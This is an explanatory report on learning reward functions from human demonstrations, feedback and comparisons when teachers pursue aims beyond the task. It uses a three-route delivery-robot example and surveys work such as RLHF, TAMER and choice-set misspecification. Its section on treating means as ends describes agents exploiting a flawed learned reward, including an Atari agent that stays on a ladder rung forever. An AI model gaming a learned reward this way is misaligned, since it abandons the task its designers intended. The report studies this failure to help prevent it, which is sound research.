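# Learning reward functions from human teachers whose goals diverge from task performance

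## How machines learn a reward from people

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour and judgements to estimate a numerical measure of how well a machine is doing, then train the machine to score highly on it. Engineers use them when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but nobody knows how to define one as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

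Every method for learning a reward from people relies on an assumption about the person. Usually the assumption is that they want the task done and give demonstrations or feedback accordingly, with occasional mistakes. But people often want other things as well. Someone steering a robot may be curious about a corridor nobody has tried, and someone scoring its moves may press the "good" button to encourage it, or stop pressing out of boredom.

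### Agents, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. At each step it is in some state (for a robot, its position and sensor readings) and takes an action, which leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. A reward is a number that measures how good that step was. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) sets out the usual convention, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

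A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Below, that policy is always the best one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward, while in reward learning the system learns it from a teacher, meaning anyone who provides demonstrations, scores or comparisons. The task reward measures success on the task the system is meant to learn. An own aim is anything else the teacher pursues through actions or feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) separates two levels of performance: how well an agent maximises the objective built from the human signal, and how well it does the task. Many agents in the paper's experiments did well on the first and badly on the second.

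### A robot with three routes

A delivery robot leaves a depot by one of three routes. Route A always gives a task reward of 10. Route B always gives 6, and the teacher has never travelled it. Route C gives 18 or 0 with equal chance, so 9 on average. Each trip is a single choice, so the Q values are 10, 6 and 9. The best policy is to take A every time. Each trip by B gives 4 less than A, and each trip by C gives 1 less on average.

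A teacher may still favour B, because it is new, or C, because 18 would be exciting. A dislike of risk is harder to spot, since A is both the safest route and the best. It shows only when the teacher ranks B against C and prefers B's certain 6 to C's gamble, which is worth 9 on average.

### Demonstrations

The most direct way to teach a system a task is to demonstrate it. A person operates the robot, the system records which action the person took in each state, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it.

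The algorithm needs a teacher model, an assumption about how a person's aims produce the actions on record. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used one that researchers still rely on. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected return:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / (sum of exp(βQ(s,b)) over every available action b)

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α and describe it as their degree of confidence in the expert. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, taking each route on a third of trips. At β = 1, the formula gives A 72% of trips, C 27% and B about 1%. At β = 3, A gets 95%. These values depend on the units of pay because the formula uses only the product of β and Q.

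The exponential form is used partly for convenience, but there are also arguments for it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds an interpretation in which finding the best option takes effort. It also notes that the formula obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so opening a fourth route would leave the ratio of A trips to C trips unchanged. An alternative it mentions is the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person maximises a value plus random noise.

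Once the teacher model is fixed, the system infers the reward using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior over possible reward functions, multiplies each function's probability by the probability of the observed actions under that function, and rescales. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, because many of them fit the same behaviour. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's small examples, an expert keeps steering back towards one state, and a high reward at any of three different states would explain this behaviour.

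Their paper states its assumptions about the expert more explicitly than most. The expert tries to maximise total reward, and so does not, in their example, take random actions to explore. The expert also follows a fixed policy that does not change with experience. They tested the method against an earlier algorithm in randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with two simulated experts, one whose learning they had cut short and one who looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Both experts could make mistakes, but they aimed only to maximise the reward. The new method recovered the rewards more accurately than the earlier one.

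### Evaluative feedback

A teacher who cannot perform a task may still be able to judge how well an agent performs it. For example, a person who cannot fly a helicopter can see that one is about to crash. Such a teacher can give evaluative feedback, which is a positive or negative signal in response to the agent's behaviour. A teacher who gives this feedback while the agent acts is called a trainer.

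The best-known design is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tried on Tetris. It learns a function H(s,a) that predicts the score the trainer would give action a in state s. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the loop. At each time step, the program reads any signal the trainer has given since the last one. If there is a signal, the program adjusts H to reduce the error in its prediction. If there is no signal, it leaves H unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score in the new state.

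People take time to react, so when several time steps pass each second, a person's button press can't be treated as feedback on just the latest one. The program therefore spreads the credit over recent actions according to how long people typically take to respond.

In TAMER, Knox and Stone treat the trainer's signal as a judgment of the action itself, because a good trainer has already considered where the action leads. TAMER therefore does not add up future scores. Knox and Stone also keep H separate from an ordinary reward, partly because trainers do not give scores the way an environment gives points. In Tetris, the agent was clearing more than 50 lines on average by its third game, and Knox and Stone report that it learned ten times faster than the best autonomous learners of the day.

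TAMER has no β and no explicit formula for error, but fitting H to many signals smooths out the occasional stray one. The assumption about the person is in the problem statement, where the trainer understands a predefined measure of performance and gives signals that correlate with an assessment of it. Yet Knox and Stone also say that the trainer alone defines the best policy, and could train the agent to do anything the model can represent. Suppose a trainer gives the robot half a point for A and a full point for B, because B is more interesting to watch. TAMER will send the robot down B, which is correct learning by TAMER's own standard.

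Jeon and colleagues showed how to bring scores under an exponential formula as well. They treat "good" as a choice between what the robot did and what the trainer expected it to do:

P(good) = exp(βr(did)) / (exp(βr(did)) + exp(βr(expected)))

where r is the reward of the whole course of behaviour. If the trainer expected C and the robot took A, then at β = 1 and going by average pay, the chance of a "good" is 73%.

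### Comparisons

Putting a number on behaviour is awkward, and saying which of two things is better is easier. In the third channel the teacher sees two pieces of behaviour and picks one. The usual teacher model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r(1)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Many versions multiply the difference by β, as with demonstrations. For the robot at β = 1, a teacher judging by average pay prefers A to C 73% of the time, C to B 95% and A to B 98%. (The teacher has to be comparing routes here, and not single trips. Anyone shown a lucky run down C beside a run down A would rightly say that 18 beats 10.)

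Christiano and colleagues made learning from comparisons work at scale. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward to each moment and was trained to make the contractors' answers more probable under the formula. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the reward model's current estimates and produced new clips to compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious.

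With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score, apparently because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas the game gives points only for passing a car. That result comes from a single run with human feedback, but it suggests that a teacher who departs from the official score can sometimes help.

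In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used two of the channels in turn to train language models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on the reward model. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

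Bradley–Terry is still the default model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the name for this whole procedure, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). Comparisons have become so common that people often use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). But their survey of 141 papers found many other kinds of feedback.

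### Everything else is noise

The exponential formulas for demonstrations, scores and comparisons are essentially the same. Jeon and colleagues' central point was that in each case a person picks from a set of options with a probability that rises exponentially with reward, and only the options differ. One system can therefore learn from all three, but they also share a weakness. The formula represents what the person wants as the reward, and everything else that affects the choice has to go into β.

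Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the usual practice as fixing β at a single value for all annotators and comparisons. This amounts to treating every departure from the reward as random, but real departures often have a pattern. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes this point about people's actions and concludes that if the formula cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that the formula models only a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration.

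Simulated teachers can hide the problem because they have no aims of their own for an algorithm to get wrong. *MAVRL* (2026), for instance, uses simulated teachers that produce demonstrations and comparisons from the standard formulas, with a separate β for each. Such teachers are useful for checking that an algorithm works as designed.

### Telling an own aim from a mistake

A teacher might send the robot down B because she pressed the wrong key. This is noise, which has no reason behind it and matters less and less over many trips. She might instead believe that B's reward is 12, a mistake she will repeat until someone shows her the reward table. Or she might think the robot should stay off the busy road that A follows, whatever the reward. Then she and the designers disagree about what the task is, and the table won't change her mind because she thinks its numbers are wrong.

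Now suppose she knows that A earns more and agrees that the robot should learn to earn the most, but picks B because she wants to see it. Her curiosity is an aim of her own. Correcting her facts or clarifying the task will not remove it, though it may fade once she has seen the route.

Researchers tend to use different categories from the ones in this report. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a "stochastic" teacher, who is unreliable mainly on close calls, with a "mistaken" one, whose answers flip at random 10% or 15% of the time on easy and hard questions alike. Both count as noise in this report. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful. That preference is closer to a mistake.

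Whether an aim counts as the annotator's own also depends on the task. An annotator who chooses between two medical answers by how entertaining they are is pursuing an aim of their own. But in *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked annotators to rank replies from social chat characters by how engaging they were, so favoring entertaining replies was close to what the task required.

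Even when the task is fixed, it is sometimes unclear whether a teacher's ranking reflects a bias or her real preference. Horter and colleagues count heightened sensitivity to losses as a cognitive bias, assuming that a truer preference lies underneath. A teacher who ranks B above C because she hates the thought of earning nothing might agree that this is a bias, or she might say that she meant it, and her ranking would be the same in both cases.

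The standard formula cannot describe a teacher who regularly favours B, for any positive β. Lowering β moves the probability of each route closer to a third, but A stays more likely than C, and C more likely than B. If a demonstrator takes B on most trips, a learner that relies on the formula can only conclude that B has the highest reward.

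## What is learned when the teacher also wants something else

A teacher who keeps choosing route B out of curiosity is still maximising something, and the simplest way to write it down is as a sum:

U(x) = r(x) + λw(x)

Let x be an option such as a route, r(x) its task reward, and w(x) a measure of how well it serves the teacher's own aim. The weight λ is the amount of task reward the teacher would give up for one more unit of w. The standard formulas correspond to λ = 0. Real motives may not simply add together (for example, curiosity might matter only once the pay is acceptable), but the sum r(x) + λw(x) is enough to show what goes wrong.

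The learner fits a model that includes the task reward r but omits the teacher's other aim, λw. The learned reward may then include that aim as if it were part of the task. If the reward model cannot represent the aim, the learner may treat the aim's effect on her choices as noise and lower its estimate of β, which measures how reliably she chooses options with higher reward. If the aim changes with what the teacher has already seen, no fixed reward will fit her choices.

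### When the reward model absorbs the aim

Suppose the teacher compares A with B many times, has a β of 1, and picks B in 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of the odds of picking B equals the difference in utility:

ln(P(B)/P(A)) = (r(B) − r(A)) + λ(w(B) − w(A))

The left side is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A task-only model has no second term on the right, so the learner concludes that B's task reward is 1.39 higher than A's. B's true task reward is 6 and A's is 10, a difference of −4, so the teacher's own aim must have contributed about 5.4. A robot trained on the learned reward takes B every time and gets 4 less task reward per trip than it would by taking A.

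Collecting more comparisons makes this worse. After 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. After 10,000, it runs from 1.34 to 1.44, and the true value of −4 is still far outside it. If a learner considers only two hypotheses, "B is better by 1.39" and "A is better by 4", ten comparisons, eight of them for B, shift the odds towards the false one by a factor of more than 600 billion. Testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same teacher won't expose the error either, because the model predicts her answers as well as any model could.

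A weaker aim can do less harm. If her curiosity about B were worth 3, she would pick A 73% of the time, and the learner would infer that A is better by 1. This underestimates A's true advantage of 4, but the robot still chooses the better route and loses nothing. If a toll of 2 were then added to route A, the robot would switch to B, although A would still earn 2 more.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general condition for this kind of absorption. Its model adds a "default" to each comparison, a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to the reward the designers want. If the default is the difference between two fixed scores, one for each option, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the data exactly and adds those scores to the reward. A steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats would have this effect, as does a steady curiosity about B.

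Different teachers may also have different aims. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on an answer that the learner cannot see, and proves that standard preference learning combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose three teachers in five rank the routes by pay (A, C, B), while the other two are tired of watching A and rank them C, B, A. If every pair comes up equally often and nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of its comparisons and C wins 70%, so the robot takes C even though most teachers prefer A.

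### When the learner treats the aim as noise

The reward model could account for the teacher's curiosity about B only because it could give B its own score. Suppose instead that it scores routes only by their average pay, and that the learner estimates β from equal numbers of comparisons between each pair of routes. The teacher's real β is still 1, and her curiosity about B is worth 2. She prefers A to B 88% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and C to B 73% of the time. The best-fitting β is about 0.46.

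The learner still ranks the routes correctly, but it treats her as much less reliable than she is. According to Xing, the information a label carries about the reward grows with the square of β, so this learner would treat each of her close calls as carrying about a fifth of the information it really does. If her curiosity is worth 5.4, the best estimate of β falls to zero, and the learner ignores her labels.

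Many systems fix β in advance, so the teacher's own aim distorts the learned reward instead. If β is fixed at 1 and the learner fits the weight on pay, the same strong curiosity produces a weight of about −0.4, and the learner infers that she prefers routes that pay badly. This is worse than learning a bonus for B, because a robot with a negative weight on pay would look for the lowest-paying route in any new city.

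A similar problem arises with physical robots. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) analysed people's corrections to a robot in the middle of a task, varying which features the robot's model included. When a correction concerned a feature missing from the model, the estimated β was close to 0. Methods with a fixed β instead changed their weights on the features they had, and so learned things that nobody had meant to teach. A low β is a fairly sensible response when a robot can't represent the reason for a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) recommends this response, and found that it reduced unintended learning without hurting performance when the corrections were relevant.

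### When no fixed reward fits

A teacher's curiosity about route B may fade once she has seen it. Suppose curiosity at first adds 5.4 to the value she places on B and later adds nothing, so that she initially picks B in 80% of comparisons and later in 2%. If half the data come from each period, she picks B 41% of the time overall, and the learner infers that A is better by 0.37, which doesn't match her preferences in either period. Designers can add her history to the state, so that "B, never visited" and "B, visited five times" have separate rewards. But the reward model can then include her curiosity in the reward again, and give the robot extra reward for visiting B while B is new.

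Some of these failures can be detected in the data. Xing proves that a single score per option can represent a set of comparisons only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. For the steadily curious teacher, the log-odds are −1.39 for A over B, 2.39 for B over C, and −1 for C over A. They sum to zero, so the test detects no problem. If she is instead curious about B only when she sees it next to A, and otherwise judges by pay, the log-odds for B over C become −3, the sum becomes −5.39, and no reward function fits.

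People usually fit a Bradley–Terry model without checking this, which can produce odd rankings. In one of Xing's examples, most raters choose the better item in every pair, yet the fitted model ranks the second-best item first. The raters easily see that the second-best item is better than the worst but can barely tell the best from the worst, so the second-best beats the worst by a larger margin. Xing also found more circularity in human votes on pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention or voters with aims of their own could produce this circularity, and the votes alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

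There are also preferences that no reward function can express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to natural examples in their earlier work.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how she chooses. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, biases and mistakes included. The observer sees only the policy but knows it perfectly, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data. Making the teacher model more flexible would therefore not be enough to learn both from her behaviour.

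Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because whatever the reward, some planner produces that policy. Suppose a demonstrator always takes route B. She may not care which route she takes and would take B regardless, she may want to take B and plan perfectly, or she may want to avoid B and pick the worst option every time. All three explanations predict her behaviour without error. A robot that cannot choose between them has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

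This ambiguity differs from the familiar one in inverse reinforcement learning because, with an unknown planner, the candidates include both the reward and its exact opposite. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 theorem of Magnac and Thesmar that if the planner is known and follows the standard exponential form, behaviour determines the reward except for a "potential", a number attached to each state that shifts rewards without changing the best policy. According to Skalse and Abate, the ambiguity that remains under the standard teacher models is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

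In the second half of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not rule out the absurd accounts of the demonstrator. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and the planner. Any account that reproduces the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and each absurd account needs only a few extra instructions beyond that, so all three are about as short as an account can be. A realistic account would have to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

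The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, based on the variety of human biases and on disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational. Part of the argument holds without this conjecture. If the reward in the realistic account is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it minimises where it used to maximise, the behaviour is identical and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

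One of the paper's examples is close to the case of a teacher with other aims. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

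A teacher's own aims add a difficulty that remains even when the planner is known. The exponential formula with a positive β rules out the demonstrator who always fails and the one who doesn't care. In a one-step choice like the robot's, it lets the learner recover U up to a constant. But the designers wanted the task reward r, and any r is consistent with U if the teacher's own aim makes up the difference. The 1.39 in the curious teacher's comparisons could be −4 from the task plus 5.39 from the teacher's own aim, or 1.39 plus 0, or 10 minus 8.61.

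### Assumptions and other data

The usual reply is that nobody has to start from nothing, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

Economists have long worked this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to make the problem solvable. One is to assume the reward when it is obvious, such as 1 for a server who wins the game and 0 for one who loses, and then infer the player's beliefs from their behaviour. Another is to fix one reward per state in advance, which leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as free numbers in the policy. A third is to run experiments that change the environment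 and see how people respond.

An experiment of this kind would work on the curious teacher. The designers could raise B's reward from 6 to 8 and tell her. If the sum at the start of the section describes her, she will now pick B 97% of the time, up from 80%. These two rates give two equations, whose only solution is β = 1 and a curiosity worth 5.4. But to do this the designers need to know the reward, which is what a reward learner is supposed to find out. They would have to measure her curiosity on a task where they know the reward, then assume that it is the same on a task where they don't.

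*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a learner can isolate the unbiased part of people's rewards if everyone cares about all of that part and no irrelevant influence is shared by everyone. These assumptions are modest, and they would let the learner filter out one teacher's fondness for B. But the second fails if every teacher is curious about B, which is the case that matters here.

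Skalse and Abate found that the standard teacher models are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. A slight error in the discount factor, or in the model of how actions lead to new states, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They also cite a more encouraging 2021 experiment by Chan and others, in which the error in the inferred reward shrank as the teacher model became more accurate.

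Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show more precisely what an experiment can add to passive observation. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds or fails, and may misperceive the outcomes. If he sees half of all failures as successes, an option that works 60% of the time looks to him as if it works 80% of the time. He then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 80% of the time, so watching his choices for longer never helps to tell the two apart.

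They then let the observer intervene and force an option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it. A user with strong enough confirmation bias explains away the failures of an option he already trusts and keeps choosing it, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the test cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one whose only bias is to overlook some successes, because both register every failure. These users have distorted perceptions rather than goals of their own, but with teachers who do have their own goals, too, an intervention helps only if the competing explanations predict different responses to it.

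Other kinds of data can help without any intervention. In a study of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times gave information about how much two options differed, which single answers did not. Gaze direction acted as a default, biasing the answer toward one option. A quick "B" may therefore indicate a different-sized gap between the options than a slow "B", but response time doesn't show why the person wanted B.

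### When the learner takes means for ends

In the cases so far, the teacher's own aim has competed with the task. A teacher can also value something because it helps with the task, and a learner that treats it as valuable in itself may do very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

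The formal example has three states. The "common" state gives a reward of 0. From there the agent can try to move to the "instrumental" state, which gives a reward of −1, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental state it can stay put or move to the "terminal" state, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

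With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the best policy is always to move. A full round lasts 102 steps on average, about 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and yields 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1, it gives 21 for a full round, or about 0.21 per step, but 1 per step for staying in the instrumental state. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

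To state this generally, Marklund and colleagues use the value V of a state, which measures how much future reward to expect from there, relative to the average. Apart from shifting and rescaling, a learned reward "conflates" reward and value if it has the form

(1 − κ)r + κV

for some κ between 0 and 1, not counting 0. (They write β for κ, but β has another meaning here.) With the numbers above, the instrumental state has a reward of −1, but its value is 18.6 higher than the common state's, because the prize is one step away. They prove that however small κ is, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead the agent to settle in the instrumental state. With 10% conflation, their proof needs M above 900 and ε below 1/30.

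Human comparisons could easily produce this kind of reward. Someone judging two short clips may well consider where each clip ends as well as what happens in it. If people add the value of the final state to the rewards they saw, but the learner assumes they added up only the rewards, it learns V instead of r from comparisons of single steps. This is complete conflation, and at ε = 0.01 any M above about 1.01 is enough for the worst outcome. Longer clips give a mixture of r and V.

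The closest real case comes from an experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which Ibarz and others published in 2018. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the reward model rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition is probably too strict for real reward models and that their first theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect problems when the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it, undesirable in itself, is easy to repeat. Rewarding progress can also help, as it did for the contractors' agent in Enduro.

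Exploration fits their description well when the teacher values it only as a means. Suppose she approves of B because she wants someone to find out how much reward it gives. Every trip to B loses 4, but only the first provides new information. If the reward model treats her approval as reward for taking B, the robot will keep exploring a route it already knows. She might favor B in 80% of comparisons, just as a merely curious teacher would, but the right correction is different. Designers would want to remove the merely curious teacher's interest in B altogether, whereas the robot should follow this teacher's advice once because it was good advice for a single trip.

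One known remedy is to reward the agent for moving between states rather than for being in them. If the agent earns credit for entering a promising state and loses it on leaving, the best policy does not change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this method, called potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state would bring no further credit, and the penalty of 1 per step would push the agent to move on. A teacher who presses "good" each time the robot learns something new is closer to this than one who presses it whenever the robot is somewhere interesting.

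### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also misread a teacher who cares only about the task if it is wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

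A teacher's own goal can narrow her options in the same way. Suppose a demonstrator is tired of route A and doesn't consider it, then chooses C over B because it pays more. A robot that believes all three routes were open to her will infer that C pays more than B, which is true, and that C pays more than A, which is false. If it believes she was choosing between A and C, it will infer only that C pays more than A.

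Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes. The letter A means that the best option was open to the person, and B means that only the robot thought it was. The number 1 means that the robot's assumed set of options is smaller than the real one, 2 that it is larger, and 3 that the two sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks. (B1 cannot occur, because a smaller set contains nothing that the person lacked.)

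They tested the classes in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and lava in various places. In each of 24 trials per class, a simulated person chose the best route from those available to her, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and how much each extra step was worth to her. Regret is the return lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so it is negative when the robot's error about those options happens to help. The return includes 2 for reaching the goal. They also measured the change in entropy, or how spread out the robot's beliefs were, to see whether the error made the robot too confident or not confident enough.

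| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Overlapping | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Overlapping | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the robot's beliefs often shifted too little to change its route. A1 and A2 are mirror images, meaning that swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each arrangement is as likely as its mirror image and the person would choose the same thing from either set. Under those conditions, these errors are harmless on average, though any one of them can be harmful. The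 average regret in A3 was also almost zero, again with large errors in both directions.

B3 was by far the worst class, with regret reaching 24.7 in one trial. It is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and had even less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long routes.

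The sets of options in these trials were random. Freedman and colleagues also built a more realistic fifth grid, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" suggests to people. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and assumed the person had rejected it. The regret was 0.67. They suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. For the demonstrator who is tired of A, assuming more options would turn a B3 error into a B2 error, and the robot might still learn that C beats A.

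## Teachers who are still exploring the task themselves

The teachers so far have mostly known the reward for each route. A driver in her first week at the depot does not, and she can only learn it by driving. She has to try route B to learn that it yields 6, and she needs many trips on route C, which yields 18 or nothing, to learn that it averages 9. Although she wants only the task reward, a robot that assumes she already knows the best route will mistake her exploratory trips for a preference for the routes she is testing.

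### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of her situation is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses among several "arms" with unknown average payoffs. In each of T rounds, she pulls one arm and sees its payoff, but learns nothing about the others. An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's average payoff minus its own. Her regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms she pulls over the T rounds, so each trip by B adds 4 and each trip by C adds 1.

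Always taking the arm with the best average so far is a poor strategy. Suppose A is closed, the driver knows that B yields 6, and her first trip down C yields nothing. With this strategy she would never try C again, although it averages 3 more than B. Good strategies keep returning to arms that look worse until the evidence against them is strong. Even the best strategies' regret grows with the logarithm of T. Researchers call a strategy "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls towards zero.

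### Mistaking trials for preferences

Suppose the new driver takes each route ten times and then settles on A. An observer who uses the standard exponential formula with β = 1 estimates the difference in reward between two routes as the logarithm of the ratio of trips. After 30 trips, the observer concludes that all three routes are equally good. After 100 trips, A appears better than B and C by 2.1, and after 1,000 trips by 4.6. A's true advantage is 4 over B and 1 over C. The estimate depends on how long the observer watches, and it always rates B and C as equal. There is also a 38% chance that C yields more reward than A over the ten trial trips on each route, in which case the driver settles on C and the observer concludes that C is best.

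*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk. A robot that assumes she likes whatever she does most often will learn the wrong arrangement. The paper calls inferring rewards from a learner's choices the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees which arm the person pulls in each round but not the reward it gives.

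They used simulated people to test how much assuming expertise harms an observer's inferences. Each person chose repeatedly among four arms, and each arm gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0. An observer watched five choices and inferred the four probabilities, once using the correct model of how the person learned and once using an "expert" model, in which the person knows the best arm but occasionally chooses another. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer's beliefs assign to the true probabilities. An observer who has seen nothing scores 0.

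In a second experiment, a robot used each model to help the person over 50 rounds. The last two columns show how much the total payoff changed compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Score, correct model | Score, expert model | Payoff change, correct model | Payoff change, expert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best average so far, with random trials (ε-greedy) | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
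| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain arms, with noise (upper credible limit) | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal play (Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, an observer using the expert model ended up with worse beliefs than if it had seen nothing. But for two of those three, the correct model was not much better than seeing nothing. One of these two was the upper-credible-limit rule, which researchers have used to model human behaviour in bandit tasks. It was the only learner that a robot with the expert model helped.

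### Helping someone who is still learning

In the assistive bandit, the person asks for an arm, and the robot sees the request but can pull any arm. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot never sees the reward, so it has to learn about the arms' rewards from the person's requests.

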